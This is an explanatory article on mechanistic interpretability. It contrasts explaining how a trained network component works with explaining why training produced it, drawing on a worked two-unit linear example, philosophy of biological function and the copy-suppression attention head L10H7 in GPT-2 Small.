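# How a trained network's component works and why training gave it that role

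## What is the difference between how a component works and why it has its role?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network when it turns an input into an output. Researchers pick a component of the network, such as a single neuron, and try to work out what it computes. They often succeed, but they can explain why training produced a component with that role much less often. People can easily mistake an explanation of what a component does for an explanation of why it exists. For example, someone who learns that a neuron detects French may feel that they now know why the neuron is there.

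The question of why a component has its role arises because nobody puts the components in by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. No designer can explain why a particular neuron is there, so the place to look for a reason is the training run.

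### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as a sentence, is represented as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, until the last layer produces the output. The weights usually start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs.

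*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists what goes into training: an architecture (the pattern of operations and connections), a dataset, an objective, a learning rule and a choice of starting weights. A developer can inspect all of these and record every weight at every step. The paper argues that training is hard to understand because it is complex, with so many weights changing at once and affecting one another.

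The objective is usually a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Trott, in *How a model got its weights* (2026), gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and", where the next word is "sugar". The loss for this prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave "sugar", so a confident correct guess gives a small loss and a confident wrong guess gives a large one.

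Gradient descent is the standard way to reduce the loss. At each step, the computer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The new weights are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the current weights, ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The optimiser is the version of this rule that a developer chooses. Researchers studying training save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. They also record the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

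### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of similar layers. For each token, the network maintains a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared communication channel that every part of the network reads from and adds its output to. The stream at any layer therefore equals the token's initial encoding plus the outputs of all earlier parts.

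Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each token, a head weights the tokens it can draw on and brings in a mixture of what their streams hold. Neurons sit in separate blocks between the attention layers and work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function, and writes the result back. Because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, researchers also look for features, which are often directions in the space of a network's internal values that correspond to one concept. A component is any part that someone can study alone, whether a neuron, an attention head or a feature direction. Its role is what it contributes to the network's output across the data the network processes. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one identifiable computation.

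Trott gives the example of a study he did with a co-author on how small language models handle ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". One layer of Pythia-14m, a very small open model, has four attention heads. When the model processes "lamb", two of them draw on the clarifying word, one strongly, and the other two hardly do. During training, the first two heads' attention to the clarifying word rose at the same time as the model's ability to tell the meanings apart. To test whether these heads mattered, the researchers used ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component and measuring what changes. Ablating them hurt the model's performance more than ablating randomly chosen heads did. The researchers repeated the test at each checkpoint and found that ablation made no difference at the earliest ones, as expected, since the model could not yet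 do the task.

The heads in the smaller models proved brittle when the researchers varied the wording, and they may simply attend to the previous word. Trott therefore does not conclude that these are "disambiguation heads".

### The how-question and the why-question

Explaining how a component works means describing the computation that turns its inputs into its effect. For example, one of the heads above attends to the previous word and copies it. To explain why the component has its role, we have to identify what in the data, objective, architecture, optimiser or starting weights caused training to give it that role.

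Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher who studies training, made a similar distinction in a September 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. She said a researcher might find that neuron number 3,000,004 becomes active when the model is about to produce French, and might even show that increasing its activation produces more French. Neither finding explains why the model works this way. Experiments on the finished neuron do not settle whether it would have formed with half as much French in the data, or whether a run with another seed would have put French somewhere else or spread it over hundreds of neurons.

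"Why" is also ambiguous here. A person who asks it about a component may want to know any of the following.

- *What is the component good for?* An answer names its present contribution, for instance better predictions on French text. Ablation supplies evidence, though a component may matter to the output for reasons other than its supposed job.
- *What pressure made it form?* An answer names the errors that pushed its weights in this direction while they were still moving. These need not match its present use, and philosophers of biology have long disputed which of the two fixes what a part is for.
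- *Which factor of training made the difference?* An answer names something that, had it been otherwise, would have changed the outcome. It needs a contrast: the factor that explains why there is a French neuron and not none may fail to explain why there is one and not fifty.
- *Why this component rather than another?* The network has millions of neurons with the same architecture. Something made this one the French neuron and left its neighbour to do something else.

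Someone can answer one of these four questions completely and still be unable to answer the others. This is hard to demonstrate in a large model, because nobody has all four answers, but it is easy in a network small enough to solve on paper.

### Two units that share one task

Suppose each input is a single number x, and the correct output is y = x. The network has two hidden units. Unit 1 multiplies x by a weight u₁ and then by a weight v₁, unit 2 does the same with u₂ and v₂, and the network adds the results:

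output = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)x

If s is the sum in brackets, any weights with s = 1 solve the task perfectly, so the task doesn't determine how much each unit contributes. Each unit might contribute half, one might contribute everything, or unit 1 might contribute 3 and unit 2 −2. The network contains no nonlinear function, so it is a tiny deep linear network. Simon and colleagues explain that theorists like these networks because they are solvable but retain many of the characteristic behaviours of larger networks during training.

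Let unit 1 start at u₁ = v₁ = 0.1 and unit 2 at u₂ = v₂ = 0.01. For the loss take half the average squared error, with inputs whose squares average 1, which gives L = ½(1 − s)². For the learning rule take gradient flow, which is gradient descent with steps so small that the weights move continuously. The weights of unit i (1 or 2) then change at these rates:

duᵢ/dt = (1 − s)vᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = (1 − s)uᵢ

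The quantity 1 − s is the residual, the part of the task that the network still gets wrong. It affects how both units train and is the only connection between them. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) note in *Alternating Gradient Flows* that neurons in the two-layer networks they study also interact during training only through the residual, and *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) derives rate equations of the same form for units that do have a nonlinearity.

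Since uᵢ and vᵢ start equal, the equations keep them equal, and each weight grows at a rate of (1 − s) times its own current size. At any moment, therefore, every weight is its starting value multiplied by one growth factor G, and G is the same for both units. The weights of unit 1 stay ten times as large as those of unit 2, and its contribution u₁v₁ stays a hundred times as large as u₂v₂. Growth stops when s reaches 1:

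G²(0.1² + 0.01²) = 1, so G² = 1/0.0101 ≈ 99 and G ≈ 9.95

Unit 1 ends with both weights near 0.995 and contributes 0.990, about 99% of the total. Unit 2 ends with both weights near 0.0995 and contributes 0.010.

Unit 1 multiplies its input by 0.995 twice, unit 2 multiplies its input by 0.0995 twice, and the two results add up to x. This fully explains how the network works, and ablation supports it. Deleting unit 1 raises the loss from zero to about 0.49, while deleting unit 2 raises it to about 0.00005, ten thousand times less.

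Unit 1's function is equally clear, since it supplies nearly all of the slope. The residual made it grow, but the residual pushed both units upwards, and nothing in the data favours one over the other. The equations treat the units identically, so swapping their starting values and training again gives the same result with the roles reversed, and unit 2 supplies 99% of the slope. The data, loss, architecture and learning rule are the same in both runs, so unit 1 got its role in the first run because its starting weights were larger.

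This does not explain why the division is so lopsided. A few variations on the same set-up, each a short calculation, help separate the factors.

| Start of unit 1 | Start of unit 2 | Learning rule | Final share of unit 1 | Final share of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | gradient flow | 99% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | gradient flow | 1% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | gradient flow | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | all weights move at one fixed speed until the error is zero | 56% | 44% |
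| 0.05 | 0.05 | gradient flow, with unit 1 learning 4.35 times as fast | 99% | 1% |

All five networks compute y = x exactly. Which factor explains unit 1's role depends on the comparison being made. Its head start explains why it finished ahead of unit 2. The learning rule explains why unit 1 ended up supplying nearly all of the slope, because gradient flow multiplies existing weights, while a rule that adds the same amount to every weight would turn the same start into a nearly even split. The data explain why there is a slope at all, since both units would have shrunk towards zero if the target had been y = 0.

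The bottom row ends with the same weights as the top row, to three digits, but its starting weights were equal and the learning rate determined the outcome. Someone who had only the finished network could not tell which of the two histories produced it.

Some of this carries over to larger networks, at least in theory. According to a theorem in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025), the starting weights of a shallow network under gradient flow can determine which neuron learns which part of the target, while the remaining neurons stay small throughout. Kunin and colleagues describe a complication that cannot arise with two units and a single input. When neurons start very small, each one's growth rate depends on both its size and how well its output matches the residual, so a small neuron that points in a useful direction can overtake a larger one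 that does not.

The optimiser also matters when a linear network has several patterns to learn. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two training rules for this case. Under gradient flow, the network learns the patterns one at a time, strongest first, while under spectral gradient flow it learns them all at the same speed. Explanations based on starting weights also need some caution, because gradient flow is an idealisation and real training takes finite, noisy steps. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) suggests that such steps can erase traces of the starting weights that gradient flow may preserve.

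Interpretability research has so far mostly studied how components work. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that most mechanistic work "remains fundamentally descriptive", in that it identifies the computations a model performs without explaining why they developed. Such a description holds for one set of weights, but someone who knew why a component formed could predict whether the next model will have it and how to change training to prevent it.

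## What counts as a reason when nobody designed the component?

Biologists have long had to explain parts that nobody designed. People say, for example, that the heart is there to pump blood. Biologists and philosophers have drawn several distinctions to make sense of such explanations. Most of these distinctions apply to neural networks, though some fit badly.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

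The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), separated two kinds of cause. His example was a warbler that left New Hampshire one autumn to fly south. The proximate causes were immediate, such as the shortening days and the changes they triggered in its body. The ultimate causes lay in the evolutionary history that gave the bird a genetic programme for migrating when the days grow short. According to *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, a reassessment fifty years later, Mayr thought the two kinds of cause answer different questions and do not compete. A complete account of the warbler's hormones would not explain why warblers have a migration programme.

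For a neuron that detects French, the proximate causes of its activity are the input text and the model's current weights, which explain how the neuron works. The ultimate causes lie in training and explain why the neuron has that role.

Mayr would not have extended the distinction this far. He said in a recorded interview that inanimate matter has only one set of causes, while living organisms always have both. A trained network is a problem for this view because a component's effects at one step of gradient descent help explain what is there at the next. This is the kind of feedback that makes a second set of causes useful in biology. Like many lifeless things, a pebble has a history, but it lacks this feedback, since the waves that rounded it did so regardless of anything round pebbles do.

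### Tinbergen's four questions

The ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided the subject more finely in *On aims and methods of Ethology* (1963). For him, the biological study of behaviour meant asking how a behaviour works, how it develops in the individual, what its survival value is and how it evolved. Biologists now ask the same questions about organs.

| Question | The vertebrate eye | A French neuron |
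|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The lens focuses light on the retina | The neuron reads values from the residual stream, transforms them and writes a result back |
| Development | Neurons need light in order to wire the eye to the brain | The neuron's weights moved from random values to their present ones |
| Survival value | Sight helps an animal find food and avoid danger | The neuron's output lowers the loss on French text |
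| Evolution | The eye formed with a blind spot early on, and no workable intermediate forms led away from it | Either the same training run or the series of earlier models |

The idea of a mechanism applies to trained networks without difficulty. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers look for the same kind of explanation as biologists and neuroscientists, one that shows how organised interactions among parts produce a phenomenon.

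Survival value carries over less well to networks. An animal with poor sight may die young, but a network with a useless neuron keeps training with the neuron still in it. If small changes to a weight make no difference to the loss, its gradient is zero and plain gradient descent leaves it where it is. Removing it would take an extra rule such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. A component's value also depends on the text, so a neuron that lowers the loss on the training data may do harm on the text that users later give the model.

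The main difficulty is separating development from evolution, because a single training run resembles both. It resembles development because one network persists throughout, each stage builds on the last, and a developer can train a second individual from another seed. But an animal's development is guided by genes that evolution has already shaped, whereas a language model's starting weights contain nothing about French. The model learns everything specific to French during the run, through a process that responds to how well it performs. In this respect training resembles evolution, which is responsible for most of the performance-based shaping in animals.

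The other candidate for evolution is the series of earlier models, since developers keep the architectures and training methods that worked and drop those that did not. But a new model usually starts from random weights, so it inherits the conditions under which a French neuron might form, not the neuron itself. Fine-tuning is an exception because it trains an existing model further, so the new model inherits the old one's components.

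A full account of how a bird's eye develops doesn't explain why birds have the genes that make it develop that way, but a full account of a training run leaves mostly the developers' choices and the contents of the data to explain. Even in biology, Mayr's distinction is less clear than he made it. *Cause and effect in biology revisited* lists the relation between evolution and development among the current debates that the distinction affects.

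### Two accounts of function

When people ask why a part is there, they often want to know its function. Philosophers disagree about what "function" means, and the disagreement has practical consequences for networks.

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. This is called the part's causal-role function. The heart's function is to pump because pumping is its contribution to the body's capacity to circulate blood. This definition doesn't depend on the part's history, so a researcher can find causal-role functions by studying a trained network, and ablation is a natural way to test them.

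On this account, a part has a function only relative to a capacity. The French neuron helps the model predict French text well. It may also contribute to the model's tendency to slip into French when the user wrote in English, and if so, its function relative to that tendency is to cause the slip. Researchers can also divide the network into parts in different ways. Williams and colleagues doubt that any single division is correct and recommend judging a division by how well it helps researchers explain, predict and intervene.

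The rival account defines a component's function by its history. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Ruth Millikan, in 1984, and Karen Neander tied this "because" to natural selection. On their selected-effect theories, hearts have the function of pumping because pumping by earlier hearts helped their owners leave descendants who also had hearts. This explanation uses only past effects, so it avoids the odd suggestion that a future benefit brought the heart into existence.

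*Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2024) criticises selected-effect theories but acknowledges some of their advantages, including how they handle malfunction. On these theories, a heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because that is what hearts did in the past. Suppose the French neuron also becomes active on Italian text and makes the model's predictions worse. If training strengthened the neuron because of its effect on French, its response to Italian can count as a malfunction under a selected-effect theory. Under a causal-role theory, we can say only that the neuron contributes to two capacities, one of which the developers dislike.

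García-Valdecasas and Deacon also review a standard objection to the view that functions depend on selection. William Harvey discovered what the heart does two centuries before Darwin. If the view is right, Harvey had no grounds for claiming to have found the heart's function, and was merely lucky that selection had favoured pumping. Similarly, a researcher who ablates a neuron in a finished model can learn what it does without knowing whether training favoured that effect.

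### By-products, vestiges and adaptive stories

Some traits have no selected function. García-Valdecasas and Deacon give the example of heart muscle's red colour, which animals inherit as reliably as the heart's ability to pump, although the colour itself has never helped an animal. Similarly, a by-product in a network is a structure that training produced even though the structure itself never lowered the loss.

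If both of unit 1's weights in the two-unit network from the previous section start at −0.1 instead of 0.1, training proceeds as before, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Both weights end near −0.995. Unit 1 still supplies 99% of the slope, but its internal value is now negative whenever the input is positive. This regularity is a by-product with no purpose for a researcher to find, because the version with positive weights would have had the same loss at every step.

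A vestigial component lowered the loss earlier in training but is no longer useful. The biological model is the ostrich's wing, inherited from flying ancestors. García-Valdecasas and Deacon add that ostriches now use their wings for balance and display, so a wing can be a vestige of flight and still be useful. According to the fossil evidence they cite, feathers first evolved as insulation and came to serve flight much later. A French neuron might likewise have formed as a detector of accented letters and come to serve French as a whole only when other components began to use it. Ablating it at the end of training would reveal the later use.

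These cases are a problem for some selected-effect theories. García-Valdecasas and Deacon point out that the simplest versions count any inherited trait as functional, including the colour of the heart. Stronger versions require that selection favoured the trait for a particular effect. Networks need the stronger requirement, because nearly everything in a network survives to the end of training whether or not it helps.

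In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin popularized the general warning against treating every trait as an adaptation and inventing a story about what it was for. Their example was the spandrel, the tapering space left where a dome rests on rounded arches. The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice hold mosaics that fit them beautifully, but the builders did not put in the arches to make room for mosaics. As García-Valdecasas and Deacon recount, evolution also produces traits by chance and through the growth of other parts, and even passes on slightly harmful ones.

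Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, mentions another way an adaptive story can fail. Long legs may help animals escape predators, but a population might have long legs only because its founder did. Unit 1 is similar because it had a head start. Someone who knew only that the network relies on it almost entirely could easily invent a false story about why the data favoured it.

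The French neuron may well have formed because the training text contains a lot of French. That is the obvious explanation, but it would sound just as plausible if the neuron had formed for accented letters, so its plausibility is poor evidence that it is true.

### Does gradient descent select?

Selected-effect functions require selection, and it is not obvious that training involves any. In 1970, Lewontin gave a standard set of conditions for natural selection: individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect their survival and reproduction, and offspring must resemble their parents in these respects. A training run seems to meet none of them, because it has one network rather than a population, and that network changes its weights without producing offspring. Mutations also arise regardless of whether they help, whereas gradient descent calculates which changes will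 lower the loss and makes those.

One reply is that selection does not need reproduction. The philosopher Justin Garson extends selected-effect theory to processes within a single lifetime. García-Valdecasas and Deacon describe his example of the developing brain, which grows more connections between neurons than it will keep. Connections whose signals are in step tend to survive, and the others disappear. On Garson's account, this differential retention is enough for the survivors to acquire functions.

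Networks fit this account only loosely. A large network starts with a surplus of neurons with different random weights, and they compete in a sense, through the residual they share. But ordinary training doesn't remove the neurons that lose, and it extensively reshapes those that win. In Garson's examples, selection keeps some variants from an initial stock.

Arthur, a computer scientist, drops the population as well. He argues that natural selection is one form of a broader process, cumulative selection, which needs three things:

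- *Variation:* the features of a system vary randomly over time.
- *Differential persistence:* some states of the system last longer than others.
- *Memory:* the persistence of the present state is similar to that of recent ones.

His main example, adapted from Richard Dawkins and Neander, is a single combination lock that nobody copies. It has 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Someone who tried one random combination per second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit a particular 23-letter phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes, even when the letters must be found one after another. If all the unfinished wheels can spin at once, Arthur's formula gives about a minute and a half.

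Arthur's definition of cumulative selection excludes processes that generate no new variation, such as sifting gravel through a series of ever finer meshes. By the same standard, a brain that only discarded connections from an initial surplus would not count. Garson's and Arthur's accounts therefore extend the concept of selection in different ways.

Arthur then applies his conditions to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a random sample of the training data. This sampling provides variation. Weights far from the optimum have large gradients and change quickly, while weights close to it have small gradients and persist. A small learning rate provides memory. Arthur concedes that the gradient biases the variation, but compares this to selective breeding, where variation also has a direction. He offers the application "mostly to stimulate ideas", and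 it needs more work.

Selection for persistence is not always selection for low loss, because a state can persist for reasons unrelated to how good it is. If all four weights in the two-unit network start at exactly zero, the gradient is zero for every input, so the weights never move, even though the network outputs only zeros. Even from the original starting weights, unit 1's weights move about three and a half times as fast when the network is halfway to the solution as they do at the beginning.

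In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether a language model's internal states can represent things. On one family of theories, this depends on the states' functions. Goldstein and Levinstein treat training as a form of artificial selection. They agree that the changes in weights are directed, but argue that this doesn't matter because training still optimises for something, which is enough to distinguish normal from abnormal performance.

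For the why-question, what matters is whether a component is there because of its effects, as Wright's definition requires. This can be checked without first deciding what to call the process. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate that is a sum over the weights:

dL/dt = −Σⱼ (∂L/∂θⱼ)²

Each term is the part of the fall in the loss that comes from one weight's movement. In the two-unit network, the terms for unit i add up to (1 − s)²(uᵢ² + vᵢ²). Unit 1's weights are always ten times as large as unit 2's, so its total is a hundred times as large. Unit 1's growth therefore accounts for 99% of the entire fall. Its weights grew because growing lowered the loss, so unit 1 has the function of supplying the slope in Wright's sense as well as Cummins's.

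The same calculation, with the learning rate included in each term, gives about 99% for the network in which the two units started equal and unit 1 learned 4.35 times as fast. So unit 1 has the same selected function in both networks, although it came to dominate because of its starting weights in one and its learning rate in the other. A correct account of selected function can thus leave open which factor made the difference. In real training the sum is only approximate, because the steps are finite and noisy and some raise the loss.

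When natural selection has favoured a trait, biologists can often infer that the trait did better than variants that actually existed. This inference is weaker for a network's component because gradient descent makes directed changes without trying variants. The gradient shows only that a small change in a certain direction would lower the loss at that moment, so the presence of a component does not show that it beat any alternative.

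García-Valdecasas and Deacon raise a deeper objection, both to Garson's account and to the older ones. They argue that natural selection is a passive filter that does no physical work. It can only keep or discard traits that already do something useful, so it cannot be the source of their functions. This is partly true of networks. Unit 1 could grow only because its random weights already passed on a little of the input, and with all the weights at zero, training had nothing to build on. But gradient descent is not much like a filter, because it changes the weights itself. This directedness, which natural selection lacks, partly protects training from the objection.

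Their own proposal defines function by the work an organism does to resist its tendency towards disorder. A network does nothing to maintain itself, so its components would seem to have no functions on this definition. That may be a reason to reserve the word "function" for living things. Whether a component's past effects explain its presence is a separate question.

### Two networks with identical weights

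Suppose a programmer writes a two-unit network by hand, using the weights that training produced in the first run, 0.995 twice for unit 1 and 0.0995 twice for unit 2. Her network and the trained one have the same mechanism. Every ablation has the same result in both, and any correct explanation of how one works is correct for the other.

On Cummins's account, the corresponding units also have the same functions, but on a selected-effect theory they do not. If gradient descent counts as selection, unit 1 of the trained network has the function of supplying the slope, but no such process produced the handwritten unit. The handwritten unit may still have a function in the way a tool does, since the programmer presumably chose its weights for a purpose. If the weights had come from a random number generator, it would not have that kind of function either. García-Valdecasas and Deacon report the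 same complaint about organs, that a new organ that appears by mutation has no selected function in the first animal to have it, however useful it is.

The verdict of selected-effect theories is less strange if they are about why parts exist, though some people will reject them because the handwritten unit does its job just as well. The trained unit 1 dominates because it started larger, whereas the handwritten one dominates because the programmer typed larger numbers. *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), a book on meaning in AI systems, gives a similar example with a fictional network that scores loan applicants. A rejected applicant could learn why the output is a credit score from the network's training history, but not from a diagram of its 150,000 or so connections. With other training data, the same program could have learned to assess political affiliation.

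The contrast also depends on how the programmer got her numbers. If she copied them from the trained network, the handwritten network descends from it, and its unit 1 exists partly because the original unit lowered the loss. Selected-effect theories were developed to deal with copies, so they can plausibly give the copied unit the same function as the original. Developers routinely copy weights, and they tend to copy models that work well. This copying is closer to Lewontin's recipe than anything inside a single training run, but it selects whole models, so useless components are copied along with useful ones.

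Further training could give even the original handwritten unit a selected function. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that functions depend on what has recently maintained a trait, whatever first produced it. If the programmer trains her network with a weight decay of 0.01, the weights shrink until the slope settles at 0.99, where the remaining error of 0.01 pushes them up as fast as the decay pulls them down. Unit 1's weights now keep their size because of what the unit contributes to the task. If training counts as selection, the unit has acquired a function, although its weights have barely changed.

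## How can a component be explained almost fully while its origin stays unknown?

One of the most complete explanations of any part of a language model concerns L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 Small. OpenAI released this model in 2019, and it is tiny and outdated by 2026 standards. It has twelve layers with twelve heads each, and L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what L10H7 does across ordinary web text and how, and measured how much of its effect their account covers. They could not say why training had produced the head.

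### What the head does

In its last step, a language model compares the residual stream with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. Every part of the model adds its output to the stream, so a head can directly raise a token's logit by adding output that points in the same direction as that token's vector, or lower it by adding output that points the opposite way.

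L10H7 mostly lowers logits. McDougall and colleagues call its behaviour copy suppression and describe it in three steps:

1. *Copying.* Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. *Attention.* L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. *Suppression.* L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

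As a made-up example, suppose the earlier parts give "love" a probability of 60% and "war" 20%, with the other 20% spread over the rest of the vocabulary, and the head lowers the logit of "love" by 2. The probability of "love" falls to about 17% and that of "war" rises to about 42%. If the next word is "war", the loss drops from 1.61 to 0.88, but if it is "love", the loss rises from 0.51 to 1.78. With these numbers, the head lowers the average loss only if "love" is the next word in fewer than about 37% of such cases.

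Researchers had already seen this behaviour in narrower settings. In one task, indirect object identification, a sentence names two people, repeats one name and stops where the other belongs. After "John and Mary went out, and Mary gave some milk to", the answer is "John". Three heads in GPT-2 Small, known as name movers, copy "John" into the prediction, and L10H7 then makes "John" less likely. Other researchers had found heads that make the model less likely to continue a repeated sequence. McDougall and colleagues call both kinds negative heads, which mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens. L10H7 scored highest of all heads in GPT-2 Small both at suppressing the name and at opposing repeated sequences of random tokens, which suggests that one general behaviour explains both findings.

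The same seems to hold for some heads that favour facts. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al.) examined what happens when a prompt contradicts something a model has learned. It concluded that the heads promoting the factual answer do so through general copy suppression, and that strengthening them can also suppress correct facts. Someone who had studied only one of these tasks could easily have invented a purpose for the head to fit that task, such as promoting facts.

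### How the researchers established the mechanism

McDougall and colleagues first sampled from the 5% of completions on which L10H7 had the largest effect. That 5% accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss. In 80% of the sample, all three steps were visible: a token from the text was among the model's ten most confident predictions before the head acted, the head attended to that token more than to almost any other, and the token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

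They then used the weights to calculate what the head would write if it attended to a single token, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten that the head would suppress most. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

To check the attention step separately, the researchers calculated which token in the vocabulary the head L10H7 would attend to most strongly for each token the model might be predicting. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself. A head that merely looked for repeated words might produce a similar result, because GPT-2 Small uses the same vector to represent a token it has read and a token it predicts. So the researchers repeated the calculation with the representation of a token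 the model was reading instead of one it was predicting. The match was much weaker, which suggests that the head responds to predictions.

Both calculations describe an idealised head processing one token at a time. To measure how much of the head's behaviour on real text the proposed mechanism explains, the researchers ablated everything else the head does. An attention head's output is a sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to. They kept contributions from only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the others with averages. From each remaining contribution, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from.

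They compared the resulting predictions with those of the intact model by means of the KL divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token i and qᵢ is the probability after the ablation. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The share of the head's effect that the mechanism preserves is then

1 − (average divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (average divergence with the head's direct effect replaced by its average)

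This came to 76.9%. If replacing the head's direct effect moved the model's predictions by 0.100 on this measure, keeping only copy suppression would leave them 0.023 from the original. The figure therefore measures how much of the head's direct influence on the output remains when only copy suppression is kept, and it depends on what one compares.

| Restriction on the head | Quantity compared | Share preserved |
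|---|---|---|
| Attention and output both restricted | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Only the output restricted | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Only the attention restricted | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Both restricted | average change in loss | 82% |
| Both restricted | average size of the change in loss, ignoring its sign | 45% |

The last figure is low partly because errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. The KL divergence also gives little weight to tokens that the model considered unlikely, even if one of them was correct. Restricting attention or output in the same way preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, so part of the 76.9% would probably survive whatever the head did. But the mechanism fits best on the predictions that depend most on the head, and it preserved 88.1% of the effect on the top 1% of them.

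The remaining gap is mostly in explaining when the head becomes active and how strongly. In a harsher test, the researchers recomputed its attention using only the part of the stream that represents the predicted token, which preserved 25% of the effect. Allowing for related word forms and fitting an adjustment for each token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. L10H7 also worsens almost as many predictions as it improves, although it helps on average. Even so, the explanation of how it works is unusually thorough for a component of a language model.

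### Three theories of why it formed

McDougall and colleagues write, "We do not know why language models form copy suppression components". They offer three theories in an appendix that they label speculative. They also warn that the reason a head formed may differ from the main way it lowers the loss after training. For instance, L10H7 suppresses words related to the one it attends to, such as "prison" after "prisons", but it may have developed this behavior long after it formed.

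The first theory is that negative heads curb overconfidence. Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss by about 0.009 if that token is correct, but raises it by about 2.3 if another token is. The change therefore lowers the average loss only if the model is right more than about 996 times in 1,000. A head that holds down extreme predictions could prevent some large losses. To test this, the researchers suggest taking checkpoints from when the head is just forming and finding the texts on which it helps most. If the theory is right, the model should have been giving wrong tokens extremely high probabilities there.

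The naive-copying theory describes a more specific problem. Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early heads may learn to copy them without much regard for context. Negative heads would then form to correct the resulting mistakes, such as "All's fair in love and love", which the researchers count as some evidence for the theory. They suggest checking whether negative heads form at the same time as copying emerges in other heads.

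The third theory is that negative heads might have formed to cancel a bias toward repeating tokens, which comes from GPT-2 Small's tied embeddings. With tied embeddings, the model uses the same table of vectors to encode input tokens and to score possible next tokens. If no other component wrote to the stream, the logit of token j after token i would be the product of their two vectors, eᵢ·eⱼ. A vector's product with itself tends to be large, so the model would predict that every token repeats immediately.

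If L10H7 began by cancelling immediate repetition, its role must have changed since. In "All's fair in love and", the current token is "and", but the head suppresses "love", which came earlier. McDougall and colleagues propose testing whether the head attended mainly to the current token early in training, as it should have if it began this way.

The strongest negative heads they found were in GPT-2 Small and a set of similar models trained at Stanford, all of which have tied embeddings. But they also found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which don't have tied embeddings. So copy suppression doesn't require tied embeddings, though they may make it stronger. That effect is uncertain because Pythia also differs from GPT-2 Small in other ways, including being trained without dropout (discussed below).

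The researchers also subtracted each token's original encoding from the stream just after the first layer's neurons had written to it, and GPT-2 Small's average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The direct path from encoding to prediction therefore appears to do a little harm from that point on in the finished model, but this result doesn't measure how much harm it did while L10H7 was forming.

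The words that L10H7 fails to suppress are no more decisive. Many of them are function words such as "of", "that" and "their", and each theory can account for this:

- Function words tend to have short vectors in GPT-2 Small, which may make the model less confident when it predicts them, so there would be less overconfidence to curb.
- Seeing "of" once does not make a later "of" much more likely, so early heads would have had no reason to copy it.
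- Short vectors have small products with themselves, so tied embeddings would hardly cause function words to repeat.

### Why the calibration result does not decide

Some direct measurements support the overconfidence theory. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions made with 70% confidence come true 70% of the time. McDougall and colleagues used a score that is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for a model that is always completely certain. They removed the direct effect of each head in turn and recorded how the score changed. Most heads made the model more overconfident and concentrated probability on fewer tokens, whereas L10H7 stood out for doing the opposite in both respects.

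(The same appendix also says that removing L10H7's direct effect turns an overconfident model into an underconfident one. This is the opposite of what the measurements imply, so it is probably a slip.)

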